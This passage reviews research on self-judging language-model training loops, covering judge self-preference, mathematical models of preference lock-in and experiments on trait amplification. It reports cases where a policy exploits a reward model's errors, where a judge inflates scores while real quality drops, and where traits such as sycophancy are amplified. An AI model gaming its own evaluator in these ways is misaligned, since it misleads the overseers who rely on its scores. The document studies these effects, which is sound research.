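In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) removed the influence of writing style by having ten models each pick 20 of 200 ready-made story ingredients, such as a one-sentence description of a character, and then grade everyone's selections. The models had recognisable habits: half the time, a simple program could identify which model had made a selection. Yet after adjusting for the quality of the selections and the strictness of the judges, and excluding two judges that hardly distinguished between selections, the researchers found that models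 scored their own selections only 0.003 points higher on a seven-point scale. This suggests that a model's preferences when it chooses can differ from its preferences when it grades, although both come from the same weights.

Telling a judge who made a selection changed its scores. Judges gave their own selections an average of 4.92 points when the label read "your own selection" and 4.50 when it named another language model. The labels had almost the same effect on selections that other models had made.

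In Yuan and colleagues' procedure, however, the same model writes all four candidates, so a uniform bias towards its own writing would raise every score equally and leave the ranking unchanged. The bias could affect selection if some candidates looked more typical of the model than others, in which case it would work like a preference for familiar text. It could also matter if a developer mixed in answers from other sources. Using a different judge might not remove the bias completely. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) cites evidence that judges also favour models from their own family and models that behave like them.

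### The fixed-pairs test

Researchers could measure the coupling directly by giving the judge from every round the same answers to grade.

1. Before training starts, they prepare about 1,000 pairs of answers that differ only in the trait. One answer might end with a joke while the other is the same answer without it. Some pairs should contain more jokes than the model has ever produced, to tell a taste for more jokes from a taste for typical answers. These pairs never enter training.
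2. After each round, the current model grades both answers in every pair with the judging prompt that the training uses. The average difference in score is its preference.
3. The same model answers a separate set of requests that stays the same in every round. The average number of jokes is its use of the trait.
4. They plot the preference against the use of the trait, with one point for each round.

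In the earlier example with a coupling of one half, the points would be (0.5, 0.20), (0.7, 0.30), (1.0, 0.45) and so on, along a line with a slope of 0.5. A fixed judge would give a horizontal line. A falling line would mean that the judge's preference for jokes weakens as they become more common, which damps the process.

A rising line wouldn't show that the writing caused the change in judgment, because in a self-judging loop the judge also shapes the writing. Researchers could separate the two by having something other than the model reward its jokes, then testing the model's judgment on the fixed pairs. The breeding experiments on guppies and stalk-eyed flies use the same approach. Researchers would also need to check that the judge still works. When Nik Khah and Bahreini asked which of two stories was "more creative", one trained model chose a version with its words shuffled over the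 original 87 per cent of the time. Every model passed the same check when asked which was "better".

Researchers would also need to track how often the judge's choices among real candidates agree with the trait, because the trend in that agreement can be in the opposite direction, as it was in Hahm and colleagues' experiment.

No one appears to have published this test on a self-judging model, though such a study may exist. Nik Khah and Bahreini come closest, because their judges at every stage of training graded the same pairs of stories. But the two stories in each pair came from different stages, so they differed in more than predictability, and a preference for later writing could look like a preference for predictable writing.

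They also tried to build cleaner pairs, with both stories written by the same model. Asking it for an improbable story didn't make its stories less predictable. Making its word choice more random did, but some of the stories stopped making sense. Choosing the least predictable of its ordinary stories gave a smaller difference in predictability, and some of the chosen stories contradicted themselves. They never ran the judges on these pairs. A closing joke or a favourite word should be easier to add without spoiling an answer, and Hahm and colleagues built matched pairs for the word "AI".

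Nik Khah and Bahreini found that training clearly changed how the judges treated length. When they asked which story was better, Zephyr's preference for longer stories more than doubled between the untrained and final models. OLMo-2 favoured shorter stories from the start, and that preference also more than doubled. Training can therefore greatly change how a model judges a superficial trait, and the direction can differ between model families.

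## Mathematical models in which the preference follows the output

Several groups have derived mathematically how repeated rounds of selection change a model's output, both when the preference stays fixed and when it follows the output. Their equations track the shares of different outputs from round to round, much as Lande's equations track tail length. Most of this work concerns generators that train on outputs picked by users.

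### A fixed preference

The image generator Midjourney makes four pictures for each request, and the user can have a favourite enlarged. At least one public training dataset consists of these enlarged pictures. In *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*, Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024) asked what happens to a model that trains repeatedly on pictures chosen this way while the users' taste stays the same.

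In their analysis, the model produces K candidates and a user picks one. The chance of picking a candidate is proportional to e^r, where r is the reward the user attaches to it. The model then retrains until it reproduces the mix of picked outputs exactly. If there are very many candidates, the rule becomes

new share = old share × e^r ÷ (average of e^r)

Suppose that half of a model's answers are plain, with e^r = 1, and half are vivid, with e^r = 2. The share of vivid answers then goes from 50 to 67, 80, 89 and 94 per cent. The average of e^r rises from 1.5 to 1.67, 1.80, 1.89 and 1.94. Each gain equals the variance of e^r divided by its average, so the gains shrink as the answers become more alike. For any number of candidates, Ferbach and colleagues prove that

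gain in average e^r ≥ (K − 1)/K × (variance of e^r) ÷ (highest e^r present at the start)

The reward therefore keeps rising until its variance is zero. The model ends up producing only the outputs that had the highest reward at the start, in their original proportions to one another. With K candidates, an output's share can grow at most K-fold in one round, so this takes longer when K is small.

They also found that t rounds of this process, with very many candidates, give the same model as one run of reinforcement learning from human feedback. That method trains the model to increase a reward learned from people's choices, but penalizes it for departing from its original behaviour. In the equivalent run, the penalty has a weight of 1/t, so it weakens with each further round of the process.

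The experiments used CIFAR-10, a set of 60,000 small photographs in ten classes. When the reward favoured aeroplanes, the generator's output collapsed to aeroplanes within ten rounds. Another experiment rewarded a classifier's confidence in its own label, whichever class it chose. The classes still became increasingly unequal, because the classifier was more confident about some than others. An arbitrary trait can therefore spread under a reward that does not target it, as the word "AI" did in Hahm and colleagues' experiment. When two thirds of the training data were real photographs, the classes stayed roughly equal and the reward rose a little before levelling off.

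Real choosers disagree, and some may be dishonest. In *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data*, Wei and Zhang (2025) let a fraction of them choose by a different standard, as they might if a rival company had hired them. The change in the users' reward then has one part proportional to the reward's variance and another proportional to its covariance with the other standard. The reward still climbs to its maximum if the covariance is positive, but it may fall if the covariance is negative, and mixing in real data doesn't reliably prevent this. In *Convergence and Stability Analysis of Self-Consuming Generative Models with Heterogeneous Human Curation*, Zhao, Fu and Pham (2025) gave every rater different but fixed tastes and proved that the process still converges.

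A fixed preference corresponds to B = 0 in Lande's equations, so none of these models can satisfy his condition for a runaway.

### Users who come to like what they see

Wei and colleagues' model lets the preference change. It has a distribution p, which gives the share of each possible output, and a preference w, which is a list of numbers. Each output x has a list of features φ(x), such as how formal or funny it is, scaled to length 1. The reward, r(x) = w · φ(x), measures how well the features match the preference and always lies between −1 and 1.

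Each round has three steps.

1. The model produces K candidates, and a user picks one with a chance proportional to e^(τr). The number τ is the sharpness of choice. Between two candidates with rewards of 0.8 and 0, a user with τ = 1 picks the better one 69 per cent of the time, and a user with τ = 5 picks it 98 per cent of the time.
2. The model retrains on a mixture in which a share η comes from the picked outputs and the rest is reference data, meaning data from outside the loop that stays the same in every round.
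3. The users' preference moves part of the way towards the average features of the new model's output. The drift rate *d* says how far, so that w′ = (1 − d)w + d × (average features).

Without reference data (η = 1), the model stops changing only when all its remaining outputs have the same reward. This can happen with any single output, when the model produces nothing else and the users' taste matches it exactly. A system with 1,000 distinguishable outputs therefore has at least 1,000 possible end states.

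Wei and colleagues' condition for lock-in depends on a gap γ, the smallest margin by which an output beats its rivals once the users' taste w matches its features. The output is certain to take over if w starts within γ/4 of those features and the rivals' combined share starts below a threshold that never exceeds γ/8. The rivals' share then shrinks by at least a constant percentage each round. If two outputs have identical features, users can't tell them apart and neither displaces the other.

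### An example with two styles

Suppose a model writes in two styles, chatty (scored +1) and formal (scored −1). Users choose among very many candidates with a choice sharpness of 1, and their preference drifts at a rate of 0.5. They start with no preference (w = 0), but 55 per cent of the answers happen to be chatty.

In the first round users pick at random, so the shares don't change. The output's average score is 0.55 − 0.45 = 0.10, and the preference moves halfway to it, from 0 to 0.05. In the second round users pick chatty answers slightly more often, which raises the average score and moves the preference up again.

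| Round | Moving preference: chatty share | Moving preference: w | Preference fixed at 0.2: chatty share | Moving preference, 70% reference data: chatty share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 55.0% | 0 | 55.0% | 55.0% |
| 1 | 55.0% | 0.05 | 64.6% | 51.5% |
| 2 | 57.5% | 0.10 | 73.1% | 50.7% |
| 3 | 62.2% | 0.17 | 80.2% | 50.4% |
| 4 | 69.9% | 0.29 | 85.8% | 50.3% |
| 5 | 80.5% | 0.45 | 90.0% | 50.2% |
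| 6 | 91.0% | 0.63 | 93.1% | 50.2% |
| 8 | 99.4% | 0.89 | 96.8% | 50.1% |

If chatty answers start at 45 per cent instead, the moving preference shifts towards formal answers, which make up 91 per cent of the total by the sixth round. The fixed preference still takes chatty answers to 90 per cent by then. So a small difference at the start can change which style wins with a moving preference, but not with a fixed one. A developer could tell the two apart by running the same loop several times from slightly different starts and checking whether the same style always wins.

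The proven condition for lock-in is much stricter than necessary in this example. Because γ is 2, the theorem applies only if w is at least 0.5 and more than 75 per cent of answers are chatty. This first happens in the sixth round, long after the outcome is settled.

### How much reference data is enough

In the last column of the table, 70 per cent of the training data is evenly split between the styles in every round. The chatty style's lead over the formal one falls from 10 percentage points to 3 in the first round and then shrinks to zero, as does the users' slight preference for the chatty style.

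A short calculation shows how much reference data this takes. Let m be the average score of the output. While m and w are both small, m changes in each round by about

Δm = ητ w − (1 − η) m

The first term is the pull of the users' preference, and the second is the pull of the reference data towards an even split. Given time, the preference catches up with the average, so w = m. The lead then grows if ητ is greater than 1 − η and dies out if it is smaller. With a sharpness of 1, the lead dies out only if reference data makes up more than half of the training data. The drift rate affects only how fast the lead grows or dies out.

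With 20 per cent reference data, the chatty share settles at about 88 per cent if it starts at 55 per cent, and at about 12 per cent if it starts at 45 per cent. If the preference were fixed, any amount of reference data, however small, would leave only one resting point. This example needs plentiful reference data to have a single resting point only because the preference moves.

Wei and colleagues prove a general version, in which every starting point leads to the same ending if η is below a limit that depends on τ. The limit is very strict because their proof allows for the worst case at every step. At a sharpness of 1, it guarantees a single ending only if reference data makes up more than 99.7 per cent of training. At the sharpness of 5 in their main experiments, picked outputs could make up no more than about one part in ten billion. The theorem shows that enough reference data always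 produces a single ending, but it doesn't show how much a developer needs.

Reference data also has to come from outside. In *When and How Human Curation Backfires*, Zhang, Wei and Zhang (2026) studied several models that train on one another's outputs. They found that stronger selection by a model's users doesn't necessarily bring the model closer to what they want, because the other models' outputs affect it too.

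### The image and text experiments

Wei and colleagues tested their predictions on the ten CIFAR-10 classes. In each round, an image generator produced 10,000 pictures, a simulated user picked 5,000 of them, and the generator trained on those. If the user initially preferred aeroplanes, their share rose from about 10 per cent to more than 95 per cent over 20 rounds. If the user initially preferred cats, cats came to dominate instead. When 90 per cent of each training set was real photographs, split evenly among the classes, all ten classes stayed close to equal whichever preference the user started with. With half real photographs, aeroplanes settled at around 50 per cent.

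In three runs, a second image generator of a different design reached only 58 to 59 per cent aeroplanes after ten rounds. Its pictures became blurrier as it trained on its own output, and the classifier that supplied the features classified them with less confidence, which slowed the selection.

The text experiments used GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, and news articles in four categories. When the initial preference was for sports, sports articles made up more than 90 per cent of the output by round 10, and an initial preference for science and technology led to the same result for that category. Reference data again steadied the mix, but less neatly than in the theory. Even when GPT-2 trained only on evenly split reference data, it didn't produce the four categories equally, and their shares fluctuated from round to round.

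These experiments only weakly test the new part of the theory. The drift rate was 0.01, so after 20 rounds the users' preference still consisted mostly of its starting value. The experiments therefore mainly show what Ferbach and colleagues had already shown for fixed preferences. When Wei and colleagues raised the drift rate to 0.3, aeroplanes took over more slowly. The early output was still a mixture of all ten classes, so the users' preference moved towards that mixture and away from aeroplanes. Their preference for aeroplanes recovered once aeroplanes dominated the output. A preference that follows the output can therefore slow selection at first.

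Wei and colleagues also tried concentrating the reference data on the classes they wanted to protect. Their aim was to keep four costly classes at 8 per cent or more each, against a user who preferred aeroplanes. When half of the training data was real photographs, split evenly between classes, all four fell short, at between 5.9 and 7.7 per cent. When only a third was real, but nearly all of it came from the four classes, they ended at between 8.4 and 11.3 per cent, and the data cost about 7 per cent more. An evenly split 80 per cent also kept them above the minimum, but cost about 50 per cent more than the targeted third. The method did less well for text, where a category with a target of 15 per cent reached 14 per cent.

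### From users to a judge

The preference in this theory belongs to people. Wei and colleagues justify the drift rule with evidence that people's opinions and writing shift after they use AI writing tools. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (2025) gives a related account in which people and language models learn from each other and become confident in false beliefs. As partial support, it reports that concepts in real chatbot conversations became less diverse after some new model versions were released.

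Wei and colleagues don't replace the users with a model judge. In a self-judging loop, w would be the judge's bias for or against a trait, and under the drift rule, training on chatty answers would make the judge score chatty answers higher. Nothing in the training procedure ensures this. The stories study by Nik Khah and Bahreini is some evidence against assuming it, because training moved the two families' preference for predictable text in opposite directions. If the judge's bias doesn't change, the column with a fixed preference describes the loop better. If training on a trait moves the bias against that trait, the change damps the loop.

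A closer match is a reward model that keeps learning from the policy's answers. In *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF*, Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026) analysed a loop in which people's real preferences are fixed but the reward model retrains on data that the policy generates. They split the effect of a policy update into the ordinary improvement in reward and the influence of the policy's answers on the next version of the reward model. Standard training ignores this influence, so the policy finds answers that the reward model wrongly scores highly, and the feedback on those answers strengthens the reward model's mistakes.

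They call this alignment collapse, and their remedy penalises policy updates that would steer the reward model. It prevented the collapse in controlled tests and in training a one-billion-parameter Llama model. In the terms used here, the coupling between policy and judge is positive because training moves the policy toward the judge's errors, and the remedy reduces that coupling. The policy and judge reinforce each other, as a runaway requires, but the loop could also settle on one bad kind of answer instead of escalating.

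### A judge made of the model's own probabilities

*Why Self-Rewarding Works* (Fu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) offers a more reassuring theory that deals directly with self-judging models. Yuan and colleagues had the model read a judging prompt and give points. This theory uses a simpler judge, which scores an answer by the logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to it, so answers the model was likely to write score higher.

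Each round of training on such scores raises every answer's probability to a power greater than 1, then rescales the results to add up to 100 per cent. If the power is 2 and three answers start at 40, 35 and 25 per cent, they move to 46, 36 and 18 per cent after one round. The first answer reaches 89 per cent after four rounds and 99 per cent after five. If a frozen copy of the original model did the scoring in the same way, the first answer would reach only 62 per cent after four rounds.

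The moving judge is faster because its preference is the output of the last round. The gap between its scores for the first two answers doubles every round, which is exponential growth of the kind Fisher described. But the process only concentrates the model on an answer it already had. The formula is the same as for conformist transmission with an exponent, so the most common answer comes to dominate regardless of its merits.

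*Self-Improvement in Language Models* (2024) calls this kind of process sharpening. Sharpening helps if the model's most likely answers are also its best, and the paper cites the success of earlier self-training methods as evidence that they often are. Even when a good answer is the most likely one, a model may rarely produce it because it spreads its probability over many alternatives. Sharpening would also lock in any useless trait of the most likely answer.

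Fu and colleagues give the process a formal guarantee, under three assumptions:

- The best model according to the training objective is one that training could actually reach.
- The model's most likely answer to any prompt always has at least some minimum probability *c*, in every round.
- That answer is always ahead of the runner-up by at least some fixed margin.

They then bound how often the final model is unsure of its own most likely answer. The bound falls in proportion to one over the square root of the number of training pairs in each round. It also contains a term for how diffuse the starting model was, which shrinks exponentially with the number of rounds. They conclude that repeated self-rewarding overcomes a poor start. One round can't do so reliably, because a model that starts out very unsure will sometimes still be unsure afterward.

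The guarantee covers only the model's confidence, so a model that gives 99 per cent of its probability to a wrong answer, or to one full of mentions of goblins, still satisfies it. Fu and colleagues say that the early rounds make the model agree with itself and don't aim to fit anyone's real preferences.

The claim about poor starts is also weaker than it looks. The minimum probability *c* covers every round, including the one before training begins, so a diffuse starting model makes *c* small and the bound's 1/√*c* term large. That term does not shrink with more rounds. By these definitions, it is always at least as large as the starting value of the term that does shrink, so more rounds can improve the guarantee by at most a factor of two.

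The bound is also of little use for answers of ordinary length. If each of 100 words in the most likely answer has a probability of 0.9, the whole answer has a probability of about 1 in 38,000. With the 6,942 pairs in Yuan and colleagues' larger round, the bound on the chance of failure is then above 1, so any probability satisfies it.

Every extra word lowers an answer's total probability, so a judge that favours probable answers would normally favour short ones. The theory avoids this problem by giving all answers the same length. The answers from Yuan and colleagues' models grew longer, which suggests that their judge was responding to something other than total probability. Real judges may still favour text they find predictable, as Wataoka and colleagues found for several models, but this is probably one preference among several.

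### Runaway or only lock-in

In Lande's condition for a runaway, B/G > c/b, *c* is the reduction in survival and is unrelated to Fu and colleagues' minimum probability.

The equation for Δm in the two-style example has the same form as Lande's equation for selection. The strength of choice b is ητ. The reference data takes the place of natural selection, with c equal to 1 − η, because it pulls the output back to a fixed mix however much users like the alternative. The coupling is 1 because the preference eventually matches the average output. Lande's condition then becomes ητ > 1 − η, the threshold found above. Without reference data, c is zero and the condition always holds.

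In Lande's model, the preference changes only when the trait does, so a population can settle anywhere along a line of equilibria. But the users' preference keeps changing until it matches the output, which leaves only a few separate equilibria. This correspondence is an interpretation, like those for shared weights and familiarity.

| Model | Does the preference follow the output? | What pulls the trait back? | Outcome |
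|---|---|---|---|
| Lande | Yes, through the genetic covariance | Lower survival | Runaway if B/G > c/b |
| Ferbach and colleagues, picked outputs only | No | Nothing | Only the outputs with the highest initial reward remain |
| Wei and colleagues, no reference data | Yes, until it matches the average output | Nothing | Lock-in on one output, which can depend on the start |
| Wei and colleagues, enough reference data | Yes | The reference data | One mixed resting point |
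| Fu and colleagues | Yes, it is the model's own output | Nothing | Lock-in on the answer that was most likely |

So in the models of Wei and Fu and their colleagues, the condition can hold without a runaway. When they use no reference data, these models only multiply the shares of existing outputs, as Ferbach and colleagues' model does, so an output with a share of zero stays at zero. Wei and colleagues prove this even for outputs that vary continuously, such as images. The preference in their model also can't grow without limit, because its length never exceeds 1. Tails in Lande's model have no such limit, because he assumes that mutation keeps supplying variation.

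The example has no ceiling if the trait is a score with no upper limit, such as the number of jokes above the usual rate, and the preference drifts as before but without a cap. Suppose the answers' scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and users reward an answer by w times its score. Picking from very many candidates then moves the whole curve up by w and leaves its width unchanged. Ferbach and colleagues' theorem doesn't cover this case because it assumes that the reward has a maximum.

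| Round | Two styles: average score | Two styles: w | Unlimited score: average | Unlimited score: w |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 0 | 0.10 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.10 |
| 4 | 0.40 | 0.29 | 0.43 | 0.30 |
| 6 | 0.82 | 0.63 | 1.24 | 0.88 |
| 8 | 0.99 | 0.89 | 3.61 | 2.55 |

The two processes are almost identical for four rounds. After that, the two-style model runs out of formal answers to replace, while the average score in the other model keeps growing by about 70 per cent a round. By the eighth round, that average is a score that fewer than one in 4,000 answers reached at the start. If the preference were capped at 1, the average would still leave its original range but would rise by no more than 1 a round, as it does with a fixed judge.

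The bell-curve treatment implicitly makes a strong assumption that a model trained on its highest-scoring answers will write answers that score higher still, with as much variety as before. A judge that favors familiar text makes this less likely to hold. If answers on the same bell curve are scored by the model's own probabilities, the average stays the same and the spread narrows every round.

A judge might have both preferences. Suppose it always gives 0.2 points per joke and also adds a tenth of the answer's log probability. The preference for jokes alone would raise the average by 0.2 every round forever. With the mild preference for familiar answers added, the average rises by 2 in total and then stops, because the answers have become too similar for the judge to find a funnier one. If the preference for jokes follows the average, as in the table, growth still ends eventually for the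 same reason, unless something keeps restoring the variety.

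## Experiments that followed traits over repeated rounds

Equations have to assume how a judge's taste and the variety of answers will change, but researchers can run the loop on real models and measure both. Few have measured both in the same experiment. A runaway would require a yes to each of four questions:

1. Did the trait move?
2. Did the judge's preference for the trait move?
3. Did the changes get larger from round to round?
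4. Did the trait pass the range that the first answers covered?

If an experiment measures only the trait, other processes can easily look like runaway selection. A fixed judge can push a trait past its starting range, and conformist copying speeds up for a while before it stalls.

### Answer length

Across the three successive models of Yuan and colleagues, the average length of answers to a standard set of requests rose from 1,092 to 1,552 and then to 2,552, an increase of 42 per cent in the first round and 64 per cent in the second. The growth sped up, as it would in a runaway. But there were only two increases, and the second round used 75 per cent more training pairs than the first, which might explain the difference.

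Yuan and colleagues tested the judge on answers that people had ranked. The share of pairs it put in the same order as people rose from 78.7 to 80.4 to 81.7 per cent. They did not track the judge's preference for length, which could have risen, fallen or stayed the same while its agreement with people improved.

The loop also included a second judge, Claude 2. Every 200 training steps, it compared the latest answers with those from the previous checkpoint, and the researchers used these comparisons to decide when to stop. If Claude 2 favored long answers, it caused part of the growth in length. Some of the extra length may have been useful, because the judging prompt gives points for covering more of the question.

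*Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (2024) attributes the growth to the judge's length bias. It reports four rounds with a smaller model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, and a new rule for choosing pairs. The preferred answer is the shortest of those scoring near the top, and the rejected answer is the longest of those scoring near the bottom. A setting called ρ (rho) defines "near" as a fraction of the gap between the best and worst scores. If the best answer scores 4.8, the worst scores 3.8 and ρ is 0.4, answers at 4.4 or above are near the top and answers at 4.2 or below are near the bottom.

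With this rule, the average answer had 1,943 characters before the loop and 2,003 after four rounds. The researchers had to tighten the rule along the way, and their trial runs give a rough measure of the pressure towards length. In the third round, with ρ at 0.32, answers grew by 63 characters. In trials of the fourth round, they grew by 63 again with ρ at 0.3 and shrank by 61 with ρ at 0.4. Equal growth at nearly equal settings fits a fixed preference for length. A growing preference should have lengthened answers more in the fourth round, although comparing two rounds can't rule out a small increase.

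### A forecast from the first round

A five-week project in July 2026 used traits that are easier to score than the usefulness of a long answer. It trained two small models, Qwen3-4B and OLMo-3-7B, either to prefer risky gambles or to write insecure code. In each round, the model wrote six answers to every prompt. A judge compared each answer with an alternative and kept the two it ranked highest, which the model then trained to imitate. The project measured the trait as the share of answers that chose the gamble for the gambling models, and as a score from 0 to 1 for how insecure their self-described coding habits were for the coding models.

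The project forecast each round from the spread of the candidates and the judge's agreement with the trait:

average of the kept answers ≈ average of all six + spread × agreement

Suppose three of the six answers choose the gamble, which makes the spread 0.5, and the agreement is 0.3. The kept answers should then choose the gamble about 65 per cent of the time, and so should the next model. The general formula also multiplies by a factor for how strict the selection is. When scores follow a bell curve and the best two of six answers are kept, this factor is about 0.95, close enough to 1 to ignore.

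Across 367 rounds, spread times agreement accounted for about 80 per cent of the variation in how far the kept answers differed from the rest. The project then predicted where each run would end, using only measurements from its first round. The average error was 0.118 on the scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.431 for a forecast of no change.

The forecast's success counts against a runaway in these runs. If the judge's preference had kept growing, a forecast that held it at its first value should have fallen further behind each round. But the forecast's error grew only from 0.100 one round ahead to 0.130 four rounds ahead. The trait moved most in the first rounds and then levelled off. However, the runs were short, and a scale that ends at 1 would hide any later acceleration.

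Most of the remaining error came from changes in agreement during a run. In one set of runs that differed only in their random numbers, these changes made the trait rise in some and fall in others. The project attributes them to the changing candidates, rather than to a change in the judge's taste. Agreement depends on which answers the judge sees as well as on its taste. For example, the reward models that disliked the word "AI" still selected for it because the answers without it were so bad.

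The judge also varied between runs. In at least one run, the judge was the original base model, which the loop did not train, so its preference could not have changed.

Two trials, each run once, deliberately changed spread and agreement. In one, the candidates had become so alike that the trait had stopped changing, and adding answers from the base model let the judge shift it again. In the other, the gambling share had risen nearly to its maximum under the base-model judge, and switching to a judge that always chose the least risky answer reversed the rise.

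### Imitation without a judge

Some of the change in a model's traits during a self-judging loop might come from training on its own text, regardless of what the judge selects. Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*. An operation is idempotent if repeating it has no further effect.

Roe and colleagues gave models one of seven traits, including sycophancy, misanthropy, a superstitious belief in luck and a mystical tone that they call "bliss". They then trained each new model on text that its predecessor had written, with no selection. GPT-4o-mini scored the strength of the trait from 1 to 100. They counted a run as amplification if, in the fourth cycle or later, the score was at least 15 points above that of the first model with the trait.

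In the imitation experiments, every new model started from the original weights, so a trait could pass from one model to the next only through the text. Most traits persisted or faded. With enough examples, bliss lasted for 20 cycles without getting stronger. The belief in luck grew when the first model trained on 24 examples and later ones on 30 or 40, but with 26 examples at the start it fell almost to zero by the sixth cycle.

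These exceptions were also hard to reproduce. Roe and colleagues took one run that had shown amplification and repeated it ten times from the same first model with new random numbers, and the trait never amplified again. Sycophancy amplified again in five of ten repeats. When they retrained the first model as well, none of the cases they tested recurred. In a separate set of 270 trials with free-form documents instead of chat answers, 12 showed amplification.

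The models that did amplify a trait tended to break down. One scored close to the maximum for belief in luck, but its answers were mostly repeated emojis. Such answers may well be outside the starting range, but they are useless, so a developer would probably notice.

Other studies have found more amplification from similar training. Roe and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Wang and colleagues in which a political bias in GPT-2 grew as the model trained on political documents it had written. Roe and colleagues also cite Ren and colleagues, who proved in 2024 that a model's initial biases must grow in an idealised version of repeated learning and supported this with an experiment on answer length. Roe and colleagues tested more traits and larger models, but they used small datasets, 12 questions per trait and only two model families, Qwen3 and Llama 3.

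### Preference training that always favours the newest model

Roe and colleagues got a different result when they replaced imitation with preference training. In each cycle, the newest model wrote the preferred answers, the original model wrote the rejected ones, and training continued from the newest model. This setup simulates users who always prefer the latest version. Belief in luck and bliss rose over the cycles under a wide range of settings, and in some runs they reached an extreme and stayed there.

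When each cycle restarted from the original weights, the amplification mostly disappeared. It appeared in only one configuration, with a constant learning rate and a large dataset, where the trait stopped rising after the second cycle.

A simplified calculation shows why restarting could matter so much. Define the newest model's lead as how much higher its log odds of showing the trait are than the original model's. The preferred and rejected answers differ by this lead, so training pushes the trait harder when the lead is larger. Suppose one cycle of training produces a push worth half the current lead. Continuing from the newest model adds the push to the existing lead, which becomes 1.5 times as large, while restarting from the original model leaves only the push, so the lead halves.

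The table shows this for a trait that appears in 10 per cent of the original model's answers and starts with a lead of 0.4.

| Cycle | Training continues from the newest model | Training restarts from the original model |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 14.2% | 14.2% |
| 1 | 16.8% | 11.9% |
| 2 | 21.5% | 10.9% |
| 3 | 30.0% | 10.5% |
| 4 | 45.7% | 10.2% |
| 5 | 69.9% | 10.1% |
| 6 | 91.4% | 10.1% |

The value of one half is invented, but any value between 0 and 1 makes one column grow and the other decay. While training continues, the lead grows in proportion to its size, as Fisher described. The judge doesn't have to learn anything for this to happen. The newest answer always wins, but this rule favours the trait more strongly as the newest model moves away from the original. Roe and colleagues also attribute the effect to pressure that compounds across cycles. The calculation predicts that the increases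 grow from one cycle to the next, but they don't report whether this happened.

Their preference training also had nothing to pull the model back toward its original behavior. It penalized departures from a reference model, but the reference was the checkpoint that started each cycle, so it moved along with the trait.

The lucky runs mostly remained coherent, unlike the imitation runs that amplified. Roe and colleagues also measured how widely each model spread its probability over possible next words, and at first this variety increased along with the trait. That matters for a runaway because a judge that favours familiar answers stops a trait from growing by making the answers too alike. In some runs with extreme settings, coherence and variety then fell sharply, and in some runs that remained readable, the sentences became very short.

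In practice, users wouldn't always prefer the newest model. Roe and colleagues accept that people may stop liking a trait at an extreme level, which would end the process.

### Judges that changed

In *A Tiny, Exact Lab for Judge-Policy Self-Play*, Sarr (2026) built a loop small enough to measure exactly how a judge changes. The writer and the judge are separate small networks. An answer is a sequence of four symbols from a set of eight, so there are 4,096 possible answers. Each has a fixed true quality that the judge can't see. Initial training gives the judge a partly correct idea of quality. The writer then trains on the judge's scores while the judge trains on the writer's output.

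Sarr could score every possible answer after every round. This meets the main requirement of the fixed-pairs test, that successive judges grade the same answers.

In five runs of the basic loop, true quality rose sharply in the first round and then almost stopped rising. By the third round the writer produced nearly the same answer every time. The judge's rank correlation with true quality fell from about 0.72 to 0.45, while its average score for the writer's answers kept going up. Since the writer had almost stopped changing, most of the later increase in scores must have come from the judge giving higher and higher scores to much the same answers.

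So the judge's preference moved towards what the writer was already producing. The writer had no variety left, so its output did not become more extreme. The output is locked in while the judge's scores keep rising, and a developer who saw only those scores would think that the model was still improving.

*Meta-Rewarding Language Models* describes a loop in which a trait and the preference for it rose together. The model also acts as a *meta-judge*, picking the better of two of its own verdicts on the same answer, and then trains on the verdicts it picked. Its verdicts came to give higher scores, and as meta-judge it became more likely to pick the verdict with the higher score.

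When two verdicts gave different scores, the meta-judge picked the higher-scoring one 63 per cent of the time in the first round and 98 per cent in the second. After two rounds of this training, the judge's average score for answers from the original Llama model had risen from 4.1 to more than 4.7 out of 5. Generosity is a poor guide to a verdict's accuracy, so the trait was largely arbitrary, and the same weights produced both the generous scores and the preference for them.

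Among the published experiments described here, this one comes closest to Fisher's process. But the preference was measured only twice, which is too few times to show whether its growth sped up. The two measurements may also come from different sets of verdicts, so part of the jump could reflect a change in the verdicts themselves. The scale ends at 5, so scores had less than one point left to rise. The researchers trained the judge only in the first two rounds. They report that the meta-judge's growing bias towards whichever verdict came first hindered further progress in the third round.

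The judge's accuracy didn't improve steadily either. Its agreement with human rankings was 63.2 per cent before the loop, and 57.7, 66.6, 63.4 and 63.0 per cent after the four rounds. A comparison model that trained only on its answers, as in the original procedure, scored 63.0, 64.1, 60.2 and 61.5 per cent after the same rounds. Yuan and colleagues had seen steady improvement in a larger model. The test had only 580 answers to 190 prompts, so differences of two or three points may be chance.

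A loop can improve its output even while its judge develops a useless bias. In the paper's main test, which adjusts for length, GPT-4 preferred the model's answers to a stronger model's 39.4 per cent of the time after four rounds, up from 22.9 per cent for the original model.

Wang, He and colleagues (2024), in *CREAM*, ran self-judging for longer, with two models of about seven billion parameters. Models of this size judged poorly when they followed a judging prompt, so the researchers used a different score:

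score = log probability under the current model − log probability under the starting model

A judge of this kind favours whatever training has already made more likely, so the difference between the newest model and the original acts as the preference, much as it did when Roe and colleagues let the newest model win every comparison.

Wang and colleagues tracked accuracy on five sets of test questions instead of a trait. The table gives the average for Llama-3.

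| Round of self-judging | Average accuracy | Change from the previous round (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80.2% | – |
| 1 | 81.0% | +0.8 |
| 2 | 80.7% | −0.3 |
| 3 | 79.3% | −1.4 |
| 4 | 75.6% | −3.8 |
| 5 | 68.6% | −7.0 |

After an early gain, the model got worse at an increasing rate. Llama-2 declined sooner, falling from 49.4 to 40.1 per cent in two rounds. Runaway selection for a useless trait could cause such a decline, but so could errors that build up in no particular direction, and equally well.

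The judge's rankings favour the second explanation. Wang and colleagues had the judges from successive rounds rank the same answers. The judges before and after the first round of self-judging ordered only 39 per cent of pairs the same way, and the next comparison gave 46 per cent. Random rankings would agree on 50 per cent. The judge's preferences therefore did not stay consistent between rounds, as a runaway requires. However, the comparisons cover only the first two rounds, and most of the decline came later.

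Roe and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Xu and colleagues, which found that reusing a model's outputs can make it more fluent but also strengthens its preference for its own writing.

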